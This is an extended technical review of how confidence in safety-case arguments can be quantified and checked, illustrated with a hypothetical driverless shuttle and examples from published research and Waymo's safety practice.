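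The result depends on each doctor completely ruling out the other's diagnosis. If each moved one percentage point from his favourite diagnosis to "undecided", the combined masses would be 49% for meningitis, 49% for concussion and 1.5% for a tumour. These figures are much more sensible, but an assessor should worry about a rule that changes the tumour's mass from 100% to 1.5% because each doctor has one point of doubt. The assessor can at least report K to show readers how much of the evidence the rule discarded.

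Other theorists have proposed rules that treat the conflict differently. Yager's rule adds the conflict to the undecided mass, which leaves almost all of the mass undecided in Zadeh's example. Bloomfield and Rushby take the large number of alternatives as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. The choice of rule in a safety case therefore needs its own justification, particularly when two test teams disagree.

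### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, represents a judgement on a claim as an opinion with four parts, which are belief *b*, disbelief *d*, uncertainty *u* and a base rate *a*. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to one. The base rate is the probability the claim would have without any evidence, and is often set at 0.5. The expected probability of the claim is *b* + *au*.

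An assessor can derive an opinion from *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations:

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The paper adds some uncertainty because the quality of the test data is unknown, then attaches the resulting opinion to a claim about the software's performance.

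This step confuses a success rate with confidence in a claim. These tests would make it almost certain that the software met a requirement to find 90% of cones, and almost certain that it failed a requirement to find 99%, yet the formulas give a belief of 0.956 in both cases. The formulas suit the statement "the software will find the next cone", but a safety case usually claims that a rate is above some limit, and the assessor has to calculate confidence in that claim separately.

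Opinions from other people may deserve less weight. The simplest form of discounting multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by the assessor's trust in the source and moves the rest to uncertainty. Suppose a contractor's opinion of the remote stop is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the assessor trusts the contractor at 0.6. The discounted opinion is (0.54, 0.03, 0.43). This method treats a doubtful source as uninformative, so it corrects too little for a contractor who always exaggerates in the same direction.

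For two independent claims with base rates of 0.5, the opinion that both are true is

b = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

and the remainder is uncertainty. The shuttle's two branches give (0.646, 0.118, 0.236). The base rate for the pair is 0.25, so the expected probability is 0.646 + 0.25 × 0.236, or 0.705, the same as in ordinary probability.

Belief in both claims together is 0.646, which is higher than the 0.60 for the intervention claim alone. This is odd, because nobody can have better grounds for believing two claims than for believing one of them. It happens because the rule counts part of the uncertainty as belief to preserve the expected probability. If a regulator set a minimum for belief, a company could sometimes reach it by adding a well-supported claim to a weak one. Setting a minimum for the expected probability instead would avoid this.

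### Giving every arrow a rule

GSN does not specify how confidence passes along the arrows of an argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) provides rules for this. Every goal, assumption and item of evidence gets an opinion. The opinions are combined with the rule for "and" if a goal needs all the goals below it, and with the rule for "or" if any one is enough. If independent lines of evidence support the same goal, their opinions are fused, which amounts to adding up the observations behind them.

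Each arrow also carries two opinions, one on whether the upper claim holds if the lower claim is true and one on whether it holds if the lower claim is false. A reviewer can therefore accept a test result and still challenge what the author concludes from it. Assumptions work the same way, so the assessor can lower their belief in an assumption and see how confidence in the top goal changes.

In the example, the top goal needs two lower goals. One has two redundant lines of support, and the other has two alternative safety measures. The three items of evidence have opinions of (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and every arrow passes on 95% of the belief below it. The resulting opinion on the top goal is (0.74, 0.05, 0.21).

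Even with perfect evidence, the belief would be only 0.86, because each arrow reduces it. With a chain of ten such arrows, it would be 0.60, the same as for ten claims at 0.95. An author could therefore raise the result by leaving out intermediate steps, which would make the argument harder to check. One of the redundant lines in the example has no evidence. This doesn't lower the result, since fusing an opinion with complete uncertainty leaves it unchanged, but a reader who saw only the 0.74 would not know that part of the argument had no evidence.

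### Updating confidence while the system runs

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use subjective logic to revise confidence after a system enters service. They tested their method on the cone detector in a driving simulator. It works through the camera images in groups of ten:

1. A monitor counts an image as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.
2. The counts of good images and violations become an opinion by the usual formulas.
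3. The method fuses this opinion with the existing opinion on the claim.
4. If there were violations, it also moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that a violation occurred.

Suppose three images in a group of ten are violations, which gives an opinion of (0.58, 0.25, 0.17). Adding these counts to the original test results would lower belief in the claim only from 0.956 to 0.955. If the penalty then moves a quarter of the belief, 0.72 remains. In the simulator, belief dropped as soon as violations occurred and recovered slowly afterwards. On a short night drive, much of the uncertainty remained because there was little evidence.

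Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose the penalty to give a prompt warning, and they say it is not a Bayesian update. An operator should therefore read 0.72 as an alarm level and no longer as an estimate of the probability that the claim is true.

The monitor has some practical weaknesses. It counts an image with no cones as a success, so a long drive on an empty road would raise confidence in the cone detector. It also needs the location of every cone, which is available in a simulator but not on a real road, where the car cannot count the cones it missed. The method also assumes that successive groups of images are independent, although they may show the same half-hidden cones. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

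### Counting doubts, or grading in words

Baconian probability, named after Francis Bacon, measures support for a claim by how many reasons for doubt, or defeaters, have been ruled out. Suppose the engineers have answered 11 of 12 defeaters in the capability branch and five of eight in the intervention branch. For the whole argument, they have answered 16 of 20. Reading this as 80% would be a mistake, because the count doesn't measure how often the claim will turn out true. Its main use is to identify the four remaining doubts, so the company knows what to work on.

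The count gives every doubt equal weight. The four that remain could all be trivial, or one could be that the supervisor's video freezes in rain. Engineers could also raise the figure to 36 of 40 by adding 20 minor doubts with easy answers, whereas finding a serious new problem would lower it. *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, from fortiss, describes a tool that labels each goal with such a count, for example 15 of 29, and converts it into values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Those values are more precise than the count justifies unless the doubts matter about equally.

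Diemert and Weber (2025) take another approach with Certus, a small programming language in which assessors grade claims in words. It has nine built-in levels, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". Each level is a fuzzy set that covers a range of belief with gradual edges. For each step of the argument, the assessor writes how the grades of the supporting claims determine the grade of the claim they support, such as by taking the lowest or something close to the average.

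Under the lowest-grade rule, a conclusion supported by ten claims graded "very high" is also graded "very high". This avoids the fall to 0.60, but it doesn't account for how doubts accumulate, since a hundred such claims would get the same grade. If the shuttle's capability claim is "very high" and its intervention claim is "uncertain", the whole argument is "uncertain".

| Calculus | Capability | Intervention | Result |
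|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.705 |
| Bayesian network | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 0.90 for, 0.02 against | 0.60 for, 0.10 against | 0.54 for, 0.12 against |
| Subjective logic | 0.90 for, 0.02 against | 0.60 for, 0.10 against | 0.65 for, 0.12 against |
| Baconian count | 11 of 12 | 5 of 8 | 16 of 20 |
| Certus, lowest grade | Very high | Uncertain | Uncertain |

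If the company required a belief of at least 0.60, the argument would pass under subjective logic but fail under Dempster–Shafer theory, even with the same judgements as inputs. The company therefore needs to specify which calculus to use when it sets a threshold.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Each of these methods can produce a reasonable answer for an example that its inventor chose. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report that became a journal article in 2017, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques: five based on Bayesian networks, six on Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one on weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced the published example and then altered it, keeping the inventors' weights and rules. They found implausible results for nine techniques. Of the other three,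 two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for the purpose.

Graydon and Holloway tested a Dempster–Shafer technique on an argument covering 21 hazards, and it scored the support for the top claim at 0.80. When they replaced the verification evidence for one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence, the score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. An engineer relying on that score might not investigate a hazard that could kill someone. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08.

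A technique based on Bayesian networks had the opposite fault, because a large change in an important input hardly affected its result. Its inventors were 85% confident that a list of hazards was complete and calculated 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the result was still 86.4%. Another technique rates a hazard log with a questionnaire on matters such as independent checking and records of staff competence. A log could get a very high rating even if detailed records showed that the two engineers working on it had a long history of incompetence.

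A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique might be accurate in most real cases, but argue that its inventors have to demonstrate this, and they found little evidence. One team had compared its technique with the judgements of 31 master's students. The students' ratings differed from the technique's by about one step on a five-point scale, which is roughly how much they differed from the students' own earlier ratings. That is encouraging, but the team had also used the students' answers to set the technique's parameters. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. This is weak evidence, because the experts had only seen a presentation.

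Graydon and Holloway propose better tests of techniques for computing confidence. Different people who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also score about the same. Across many systems, those with lower scores should have more accidents. The last test would be the most convincing, but accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

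### The work of supplying the inputs

Engineers have shown little demand for these calculations. Interviews with 19 practitioners found that they mostly gained confidence through peer review, defeaters and checklists, and preferred qualitative methods. Bloomfield and Rushby report that practitioners doubt whether a subtle assessment can be reduced to a number. Diemert and Weber identify the extra work as another important barrier.

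Diemert and Weber estimated how much work three methods would take. Their model counts the decisions an assessor has to make for an argument of about 350 claims and items of evidence. In the average case, the software supplies default settings for four steps in five. In the worst case, the assessor makes every decision.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
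|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Certus requires by far the most decisions in the worst case, where an assessor writes a separate rule for every combination of its nine levels. Two supporting claims give 81 combinations, and three give 729.

The estimated hours depend heavily on Diemert and Weber's intuitive guesses of five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for every other decision. At that rate, judging the 132 items of evidence takes 11 hours in two of the methods and 22 in Dempster–Shafer, which requires two judgements about each item. If the assessor could make both judgements in five minutes, the Dempster–Shafer total would fall from 26 hours to 15, and the three methods would take nearly the same time. Certus is also Diemert and Weber's own method, and Diemert works for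 a company that sells assurance case software.

Even 26 hours is short compared with the time it takes to write a safety case. If these estimates are roughly right and the assessor can make a sound judgement in five minutes, effort alone is a poor reason to reject the calculations. But five minutes is probably too short to judge an item such as the capability of a neural network.

### Numbers for comparison

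Bloomfield and Rushby defend a more limited use of numbers. In their method, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first resolve the defeaters and decide whether the argument is logically sound, and only then calculate confidence. They reply to Graydon and Holloway that a claim with strongly unfavourable evidence would fail this review, so good evidence elsewhere could not hide it. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation on the same approach, also excludes the numbers from overall decisions. Assessors use them to track strong and weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments.

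This deals with the most extreme counterexamples, but it relies on the reviewers' judgement rather than on the calculation. An average can still hide a claim that reviewers accept with modest confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of one claim at 95% and another at 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten claims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this split contrived, because a sensible division follows the structure of the problem, and smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence.

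It is better to weight the claims by risk, which their method allows. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the shuttle deals properly with adults, cyclists and children, but only 50% confident about reversing trucks. With equal weights, the average is 84%. Trucks accounted for 93% of the failures in the shuttle's original failure table, and with those weights the average is 53%. Dividing pedestrians into ten groups would no longer change the result, because the groups would share the same small weight. However, the assessor then needs good estimates of the risk from each hazard, which the safety case is often meant to establish.

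Confidence can also enter a risk estimate directly. If P is the probability that the argument is right, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the shuttle injures one person per billion kilometres if its argument is right and 100 if it is wrong. With P at 0.705, the overall risk is about 30 injuries per billion kilometres. Raising P to 0.95 lowers it to about six, and about five of those six come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. None of the calculi provides the figure of 100.

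If a calculus gives results that depend on how an author divides hazards, it cannot fairly rank two arguments by different authors. It is safer to compare results within a single argument, changing one input at a time. Better evidence that raised confidence in the shuttle's capability claim from 0.94 to 0.99 would increase the product from 0.705 to 0.74. Raising confidence in the intervention claim from 0.75 to 0.90 would increase it to 0.85. Intervention is also the weaker branch under the other calculi, so the company should spend its next month staging trials of the remote stop. An experienced assessor would see that at once in an argument with two branches, but might well miss it in one with 350 claims and items of evidence.

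## What makes the inputs credible

None of the calculations for the shuttle can correct a wrong input. If the company overlooks half the shuttle's failures, or tests one version of the software and runs another, the arithmetic can be perfect and the conclusion still wrong. An assessor has six inputs to check:

| Input | What it must contain | How it goes wrong | How an assessor can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
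| Acceptance threshold | A tolerable risk, the benchmark behind it and the confidence required | The company picks a benchmark that its system already beats | Ask for a version dated before the tests, and try other benchmarks |
| Failure records | Every decision, with the type of any failure, the conditions and the software version | The log contains only totals | Compare a sample of entries with the raw video and sensor data |
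| Judgement of what counted as a failure | A rule written before anyone sees the data | Staff explain failures away | Have outsiders judge a sample without seeing the company's verdicts |
| Independence between strands of evidence | The assumptions behind each strand | Two strands share a false assumption | Look for a single error that would defeat both |
| Assessor's access | The data, documents and staff needed to check each claim | The company shows only the favourable parts | List the claims that nobody outside could check |
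| Match with the deployed version | The exact configuration behind each item of evidence | An update changes the system but not the safety case | Compare the tested configuration with the one in service |

### The acceptance threshold

An estimate of ten injuries per billion kilometres does not settle whether the shuttle may run without its attendant. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 lists several principles for this decision, and each needs a benchmark:

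- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the company keeps reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The benchmark is what other safety measures could achieve.
- At least as good as the existing system, often called GAMAB after the French phrase: the new system's overall risk may not exceed that of the system it replaces, or of a comparable one.
- Positive risk balance: the vehicle must cause fewer injuries and deaths than human driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) specifies a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver, which is a stricter benchmark than the average of all vehicles on the road.

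The same shuttle can satisfy one principle and fail another. Suppose that, per billion kilometres on the same streets, modern buses with drivers injure 20 people, the shuttle with an attendant injures one, and the shuttle without an attendant injures ten. The unattended shuttle has a positive risk balance because it injures fewer people than the buses. But it replaces the attended shuttle, so it fails the requirement to be at least as good as the existing system.

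Under ALARP, the company compares the injuries attendants prevent with what the attendants cost. At 100 kilometres a day, they prevent one injury in about 3,000 years. If they cost £60,000 a year, that comes to around £180 million per injury prevented. A regulator would probably let the company remove the attendants, but would still insist on cheap measures such as driving more slowly past parked cars.

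A vehicle can also meet a single limit on overall risk and still be dangerous in some situations. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore separates global criteria from scenario-based ones. To check a global criterion, the company needs data from the vehicle's operation in its intended surroundings. The company can estimate the risk in a known scenario earlier, but then it also has to argue that unidentified scenarios will not push the risk over the limit.

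Regulators have mostly chosen human driving as the benchmark without saying exactly whose driving, or where. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds this in both UN Regulation 157 and the European Union's regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving, though only the EU regulation ties the comparison to the vehicle's operating domain.

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, proposes the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired. An earlier British consultation proposed the same standard, and 56% of respondents supported it while 39% opposed it.

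The UK government considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out of its draft principles. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results soon. The human benchmark is also uncertain, since risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures also arrive too late to help the minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as responding to hazards early and driving predictably.

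Examiners can test behaviour before a vehicle enters service, which is an advantage. But the government has to assume that vehicles that behave this way will also injure fewer people. It says it expects this and plans to check through annual monitoring. Until the monitoring results arrive, the shuttle's company would have no official number to compare with its risk estimate.

A numerical threshold also needs a level of confidence. Showing that the shuttle meets a given limit with 95% confidence takes more than three times as many injury-free kilometres as showing it with 60%. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *4.3 Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour*, part of the University of York's guidance, calls the required confidence a subjective judgement. Its "Practical guidance" section says only "To be determined". A company can at least write down its threshold and confidence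 level before it sees the test results, so that nobody can suspect it of choosing them to fit those results.

### Failure records and the cost of missing detail

The United Nations rules of June 2026 require driverless vehicles to carry a device that stores safety-relevant data, and require manufacturers to monitor and report performance in service (UN News, 2026). How much an assessor can conclude from such data depends on how detailed they are. Salako and Muhammad measured this effect in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026).

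A safety monitor can check each manoeuvre proposed by a car's main driving software and either allow it or intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening against a safe manoeuvre (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a miss). Ideally, a log records the software version, the driving conditions, the data the monitor received and its decision. Analysts later add the decision it should have made.

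Salako and Muhammad illustrate this with an invented log of 50,000 decisions, all made by one version of the software in similar conditions. It contains two false alarms, two misses and 49,996 correct decisions. A coarser log of the same driving would contain only the total of four failures. The log is only an example of what the data look like; the results come from separate calculations.

In those calculations, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails in no more than about one decision in nine billion. The assessor wants 95% confidence in a looser limit and uses conservative Bayesian inference to find out how many decisions without a failure this takes. As long as there are no failures, the amount of detail makes no difference. After a single failure, it matters enormously. The table is for a monitor that had made about 900 billion decisions before its first failure:

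| What the assessor knows about the failure | What the assessor assumes about a good monitor | Further decisions without failure needed to regain 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it happened | Its total failure rate cannot be zero | About 10 billion |
| Its type | Neither type of failure can be impossible | About 10 trillion |
| Its type | Its total failure rate cannot be zero, but one type might be impossible | No number is enough |

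At ten decisions a second, 10 billion decisions would take about 32 years and 10 trillion about 32,000 years. An assessor with the coarse log would therefore think confidence could return a thousand times sooner, even with the most cautious assumptions the log permits.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a monitor is good, meaning that it fails once in a million decisions and almost always by missing a danger. Only one in 1,000 of its failures is a false alarm. If the monitor is bad, it fails once in 10,000 decisions, always with a false alarm. The monitor then fails once in 10,000 decisions:

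- If the log does not contain the type, confidence that the monitor is good falls from 90% to about 20%.
- If the log shows a false alarm, confidence falls to about 0.02%, because a good monitor hardly ever raises one.
- If the log shows a miss, confidence rises to 100%, because a bad monitor never misses.

The 20% is a weighted average of the other two results. An assessor who works from the total is averaging over the types of failure that might have occurred, and the one that did occur may be much worse than the average. Searching for the least favourable prior does not solve this, because a calculation based only on the total ignores how failures divide into false alarms and misses. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the conservative confidence for every possible division and using the lowest. For two failures of unknown type, the possible divisions are two false alarms, two misses,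 or one of each.

The most extreme result in the table assumes that a good monitor might be incapable of one type of failure, which few engineers would defend. Tests have found both false alarms and misses in even the best pedestrian detectors, which supports a minimum rate above zero for each. The size of that minimum also affects the result, and Salako and Muhammad set it at one in a million billion, which nobody could verify. They describe their targets as illustrative and do not convert failures per decision into injuries per kilometre. The shuttle's company should not copy their numbers, but it should record the type of every failure, since the type may be impossible to reconstruct later.

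### What would have happened without the intervention

Counting failures requires first deciding which events were failures. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre and nobody else steps in, the next few seconds of data usually show whether it was right. If the monitor intervenes, it changes what happens next, so the data may not show whether the intervention was needed. For example, if the shuttle's monitor brakes and a pedestrian walks past unharmed, the braking may have saved him, or he may have been about to stop at the kerb anyway.

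Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. Starting from data recorded beforehand, they simulate the vehicle carrying on as planned. Salako and Muhammad cite a study by Schwall and colleagues that did this for automated vehicles on public roads and also modelled how other road users might have reacted. Another group ran a simulated vehicle without its safety monitor, then replayed the same runs with the monitor switched on. This allows a direct comparison, but only in simulation.

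The verdict can be very sensitive to the reconstruction. In one entry of the invented log, the car is 23.1 metres from an object and closing at 7.5 metres a second. In the next, it is 22.4 metres away and closing at 7.3. Both times, the car would reach the object in about 3.1 seconds and the monitor intervenes. Yet the first intervention is recorded as correct and the second as a false alarm. The full sensor data might justify the difference, for example by showing that the object had begun to turn away, but an assessor with only the speeds and distances could not tell.

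The shuttle's remote supervisor causes the same difficulty. Suppose he stops the shuttle 20 times in 10,000 kilometres. If it would have hit someone each time, its software fails once every 500 kilometres. If it would have braked by itself in 18 of those cases, it fails once every 5,000 kilometres. The estimated failure rate can therefore change tenfold depending on how the company's staff judge those stops.

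The analysts also have reasons to favour the company, because the software looks better if they judge the supervisor's stops unnecessary, and the monitor looks better if they judge its interventions necessary. Salako and Muhammad require analysts to fix a rule beforehand and apply it without reference to the monitor's output, but their model leaves out errors in these judgements. An assessor can allow for such errors by doing the calculation twice, first counting the disputed cases as failures and then as successes. The evidence is weak if the shuttle passes only when every disputed case is decided in the company's favour.

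### When two strands of evidence share an assumption

If one line of evidence is doubtful, a company can add another. Engineers call the result a multi-legged argument. The safety case for the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had two legs, one based on the quality of the development process and the other on direct examination of the finished software.

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) worked out how much confidence an extra argument leg can add. Each leg has evidence and assumptions. For example, 4,603 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests are representative and independent. If the assessor is only 99% sure of those assumptions, doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More tests of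 the same kind cannot remove the doubt about the assumptions.

In their main example, a leg leaves 10% doubt even if its assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. Counting the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 19%, so one leg gives 81% confidence. For two such legs, the doubt is at most

α(1 − r) + r

where α is the 10% that remains when the assumptions hold, and *r* is the chance that the assumptions of both legs are false.

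| How the two sets of assumptions relate | r | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|---|
| Both false only as often as independent doubts would be | 1% | 89.1% |
| Partly linked | 5% | 85.5% |
| Always true or false together | 10% | 81.0% |

In the last row, the extra leg adds nothing. These figures are deliberately cautious because two sound legs get no more credit than one, which limits confidence to 90%. If two sound legs made the claim certain, independent doubts would give 97.2% confidence, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be unrealistically optimistic.

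The shuttle's company could easily end up near the last row. It might present track tests and simulations as separate legs, although it weighted both by an operational profile from the same two days of trips. If those two days had unusually few deliveries, both legs would understate the danger from reversing trucks. Timed trials of the remote stop would be a more useful addition because they do not depend on data from those two days. The assessor can list the assumptions under each leg and look for any that appear in both, including unwritten ones such as a shared list of hazards.

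Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to study an argument with two legs. One leg is a mathematical check that a program meets its specification, and the other is a series of tests without failures. Either the specification or the test oracle that identifies failures may be wrong, and an engineer who misunderstood what the system was for could get both wrong.

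In a favourable example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and together they leave 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 0.014. In a less favourable example, testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.074, and adding mathematical verification lowers it only to 0.062. If errors in the specification and the oracle are very strongly correlated, adding successful verification can leave slightly more doubt than testing alone.

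Good results within a single leg can also lower confidence in the claim. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure lower it from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a clean record raises the probability of a faulty oracle from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright found these values by searching numerically for surprising cases, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. It is still reasonable to be suspicious of a very clean record. If the shuttle's log shows no near misses for a year, the assessor should ask whether the software that detects them works. The company can find out by staging some near misses and checking that they appear in the log.

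### What the assessor was allowed to see

Outsiders can only make these checks if the company lets them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a rating scheme in which missing access counts against the system. The assessor interviews the people who commission, build, run and use it, and examines its data, code and documents. The assessor then grades the process and the outcome for each of a list of topics as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The grades determine a rating for each of five stages, from defining the problem to monitoring the system in use:

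| Rating | Meaning | When a stage gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not enough access to evaluate | The assessor cannot grade some topic for lack of access |
| 2 | Below baseline expectations | Some grade is "lagging" |
| 3 | Meets the baseline but not best practice | The lowest grade is "basic" |
| 4 | Meets best practice | Every grade is "intermediate" or better |

The whole system gets the rating of its worst stage. If the shuttle's company earned top grades everywhere else but withheld its records of remote stops, the shuttle would get a 1. The company could not improve its rating by hiding a bad document, because the document would have earned at least a 2.

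Under this scheme, however, a company that cannot find one file gets the same overall rating as one that refuses to cooperate at all, although their ratings for individual stages would differ. Some readers may also see "not enough access" as a paperwork problem and "below baseline expectations" as a verdict on the product, so a company with something to hide might prefer the 1 for insufficient access.

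Kim and colleagues tried the scheme on two systems, a private company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts who had seen a ten-minute presentation about it. They describe the results as early evidence that the scheme is usable and finds problems. Nobody has yet tested whether systems with higher ratings cause less harm.

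*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns companies that develop the most advanced AI models, instead ties the confidence an auditor may express to the access the auditor has. At the lowest of its four levels, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system mostly from outside, with a little internal information. The next level takes months and includes internal documents and staff interviews. The third lasts several years and includes full access to the system's internals, and the fourth adds continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception. Audits at the lower two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. Likewise, a regulator who receives only monthly totals from the shuttle's operator can check the addition but would not notice a deleted trip.

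### Keeping the evidence matched to the system

Even complete, honestly reported evidence loses value when the system changes. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant changes to the software or surroundings, unless the assessor adds a model of the change. A neural network's version number does not fully identify the system the company tested. If an engineer raises the score a shape needs to count as a pedestrian, so that the shuttle brakes less often, the network stays the same but the shuttle detects fewer pedestrians.

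*Frontier AI Auditing* calls this configuration drift. In an AI service, it can result from a new tool, a relaxed filter or a different rule for routing requests between models. The paper proposes continuous monitoring for changes, and statistical signatures that let auditors check that the model they examined is the one in use. For the shuttle, an assessor could compare a digital fingerprint of the complete software and settings on the vehicle with the one in the test report.

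Repeating every test after every update would be very expensive, so engineers need to know which parts of the safety case an update affects. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, set out a framework for this in November 2025. It has three phases:

1. During design, engineers label each claim in the GSN diagram with the evidence behind it, the assumptions to monitor and the cost of producing the evidence again.
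2. During operation, monitors check those assumptions and update confidence in the claims. If an assumption fails or confidence drops below a set limit, such as 0.95, the claim is open again.
3. After a change, engineers class the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They replace the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones in an order that depends on cost and importance for safety, then raise the version number of each claim they have restored.

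Suppose the shuttle's company updates the software that recognises reversing trucks. The claim that the shuttle copes with a broken horn probably remains valid. The earlier tests no longer support the claim that the software recognises a truck within one second, so the company has to repeat them. The supervisor's catch rate is uncertain, because the new software may make errors that he is worse at noticing. An engineer who thought only about the changed component could easily overlook this effect on the supervisor.

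Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design phase, for an imaginary robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. Software tools check mathematical models of the robot to find out, for example, whether its safety controller can get stuck and how likely the robot is to enter a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves a changed list of the required properties, a program repeats the probability checks and redraws that part of the safety argument. The paper describes no other trigger for this update, so changing only the model might leave the old argument in place. Engineers still have to link the results of the other checks by hand.

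Automatic updating also cannot ensure that a claim means what its author thinks. One of the robot's properties is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes it switch to a cautious mode. But the published formula requires only that, at some point, the robot is in cautious mode while radiation is at the warning level, so a robot that reacted to one warning and ignored the next could satisfy it. The program would repeat the same check after every change to the list, and only a person who compared the formula with the property as stated in words would find the error.

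## How driverless cars are judged in practice

Waymo, the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, so its cars are the closest real counterpart to the shuttle without its attendant. The company publishes its crash record, its method for building a safety case and its criteria for releasing new software. These documents describe the safety case but do not reproduce it, so outsiders can follow only part of the reasoning behind the company's judgement.

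### Waymo's safety case and release decisions

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo constructs its safety case. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is how car industry standards define safety. The claim covers the whole ride-hailing service, because dispatchers and roadside crews can also cause or prevent harm. Remote staff can give a car information and directions, but they do not drive it.

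The case divides hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from everything else around the service, such as an intruder getting into the car.

For behavioural hazards, Waymo also checks whether its evidence covers different severities of harm, different driving skills, and both normal and degraded equipment. It distinguishes conflicts that the car starts from those that other road users start. The truck driver started the conflict with the Las Vegas shuttle, so the shuttle would have needed evidence about the second kind of conflict.

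Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases a new configuration of its system:

- Five concern engineering work: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, the handling of reported bugs, and the management of open risks.
- Six concern predicted driving: collision avoidance, collision rates, needless stops and strandings, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries.
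- One concerns monitoring in service, including the power to suspend the service.

The human benchmark varies between criteria. In collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. For collision rates, it compares a prediction with a benchmark derived from human driving. The prediction combines real collisions with simulated outcomes of near misses, so its accuracy depends on how well analysts reconstruct what would have happened.

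The person responsible for each method reports on the new release, a committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether to approve it. The company sets its targets before each evaluation. The board can approve a release with limits, for example by excluding dense fog, introducing the software gradually or capping the fleet's mileage. If the board expected one injury per two million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles would limit the expected number of injuries to 0.25.

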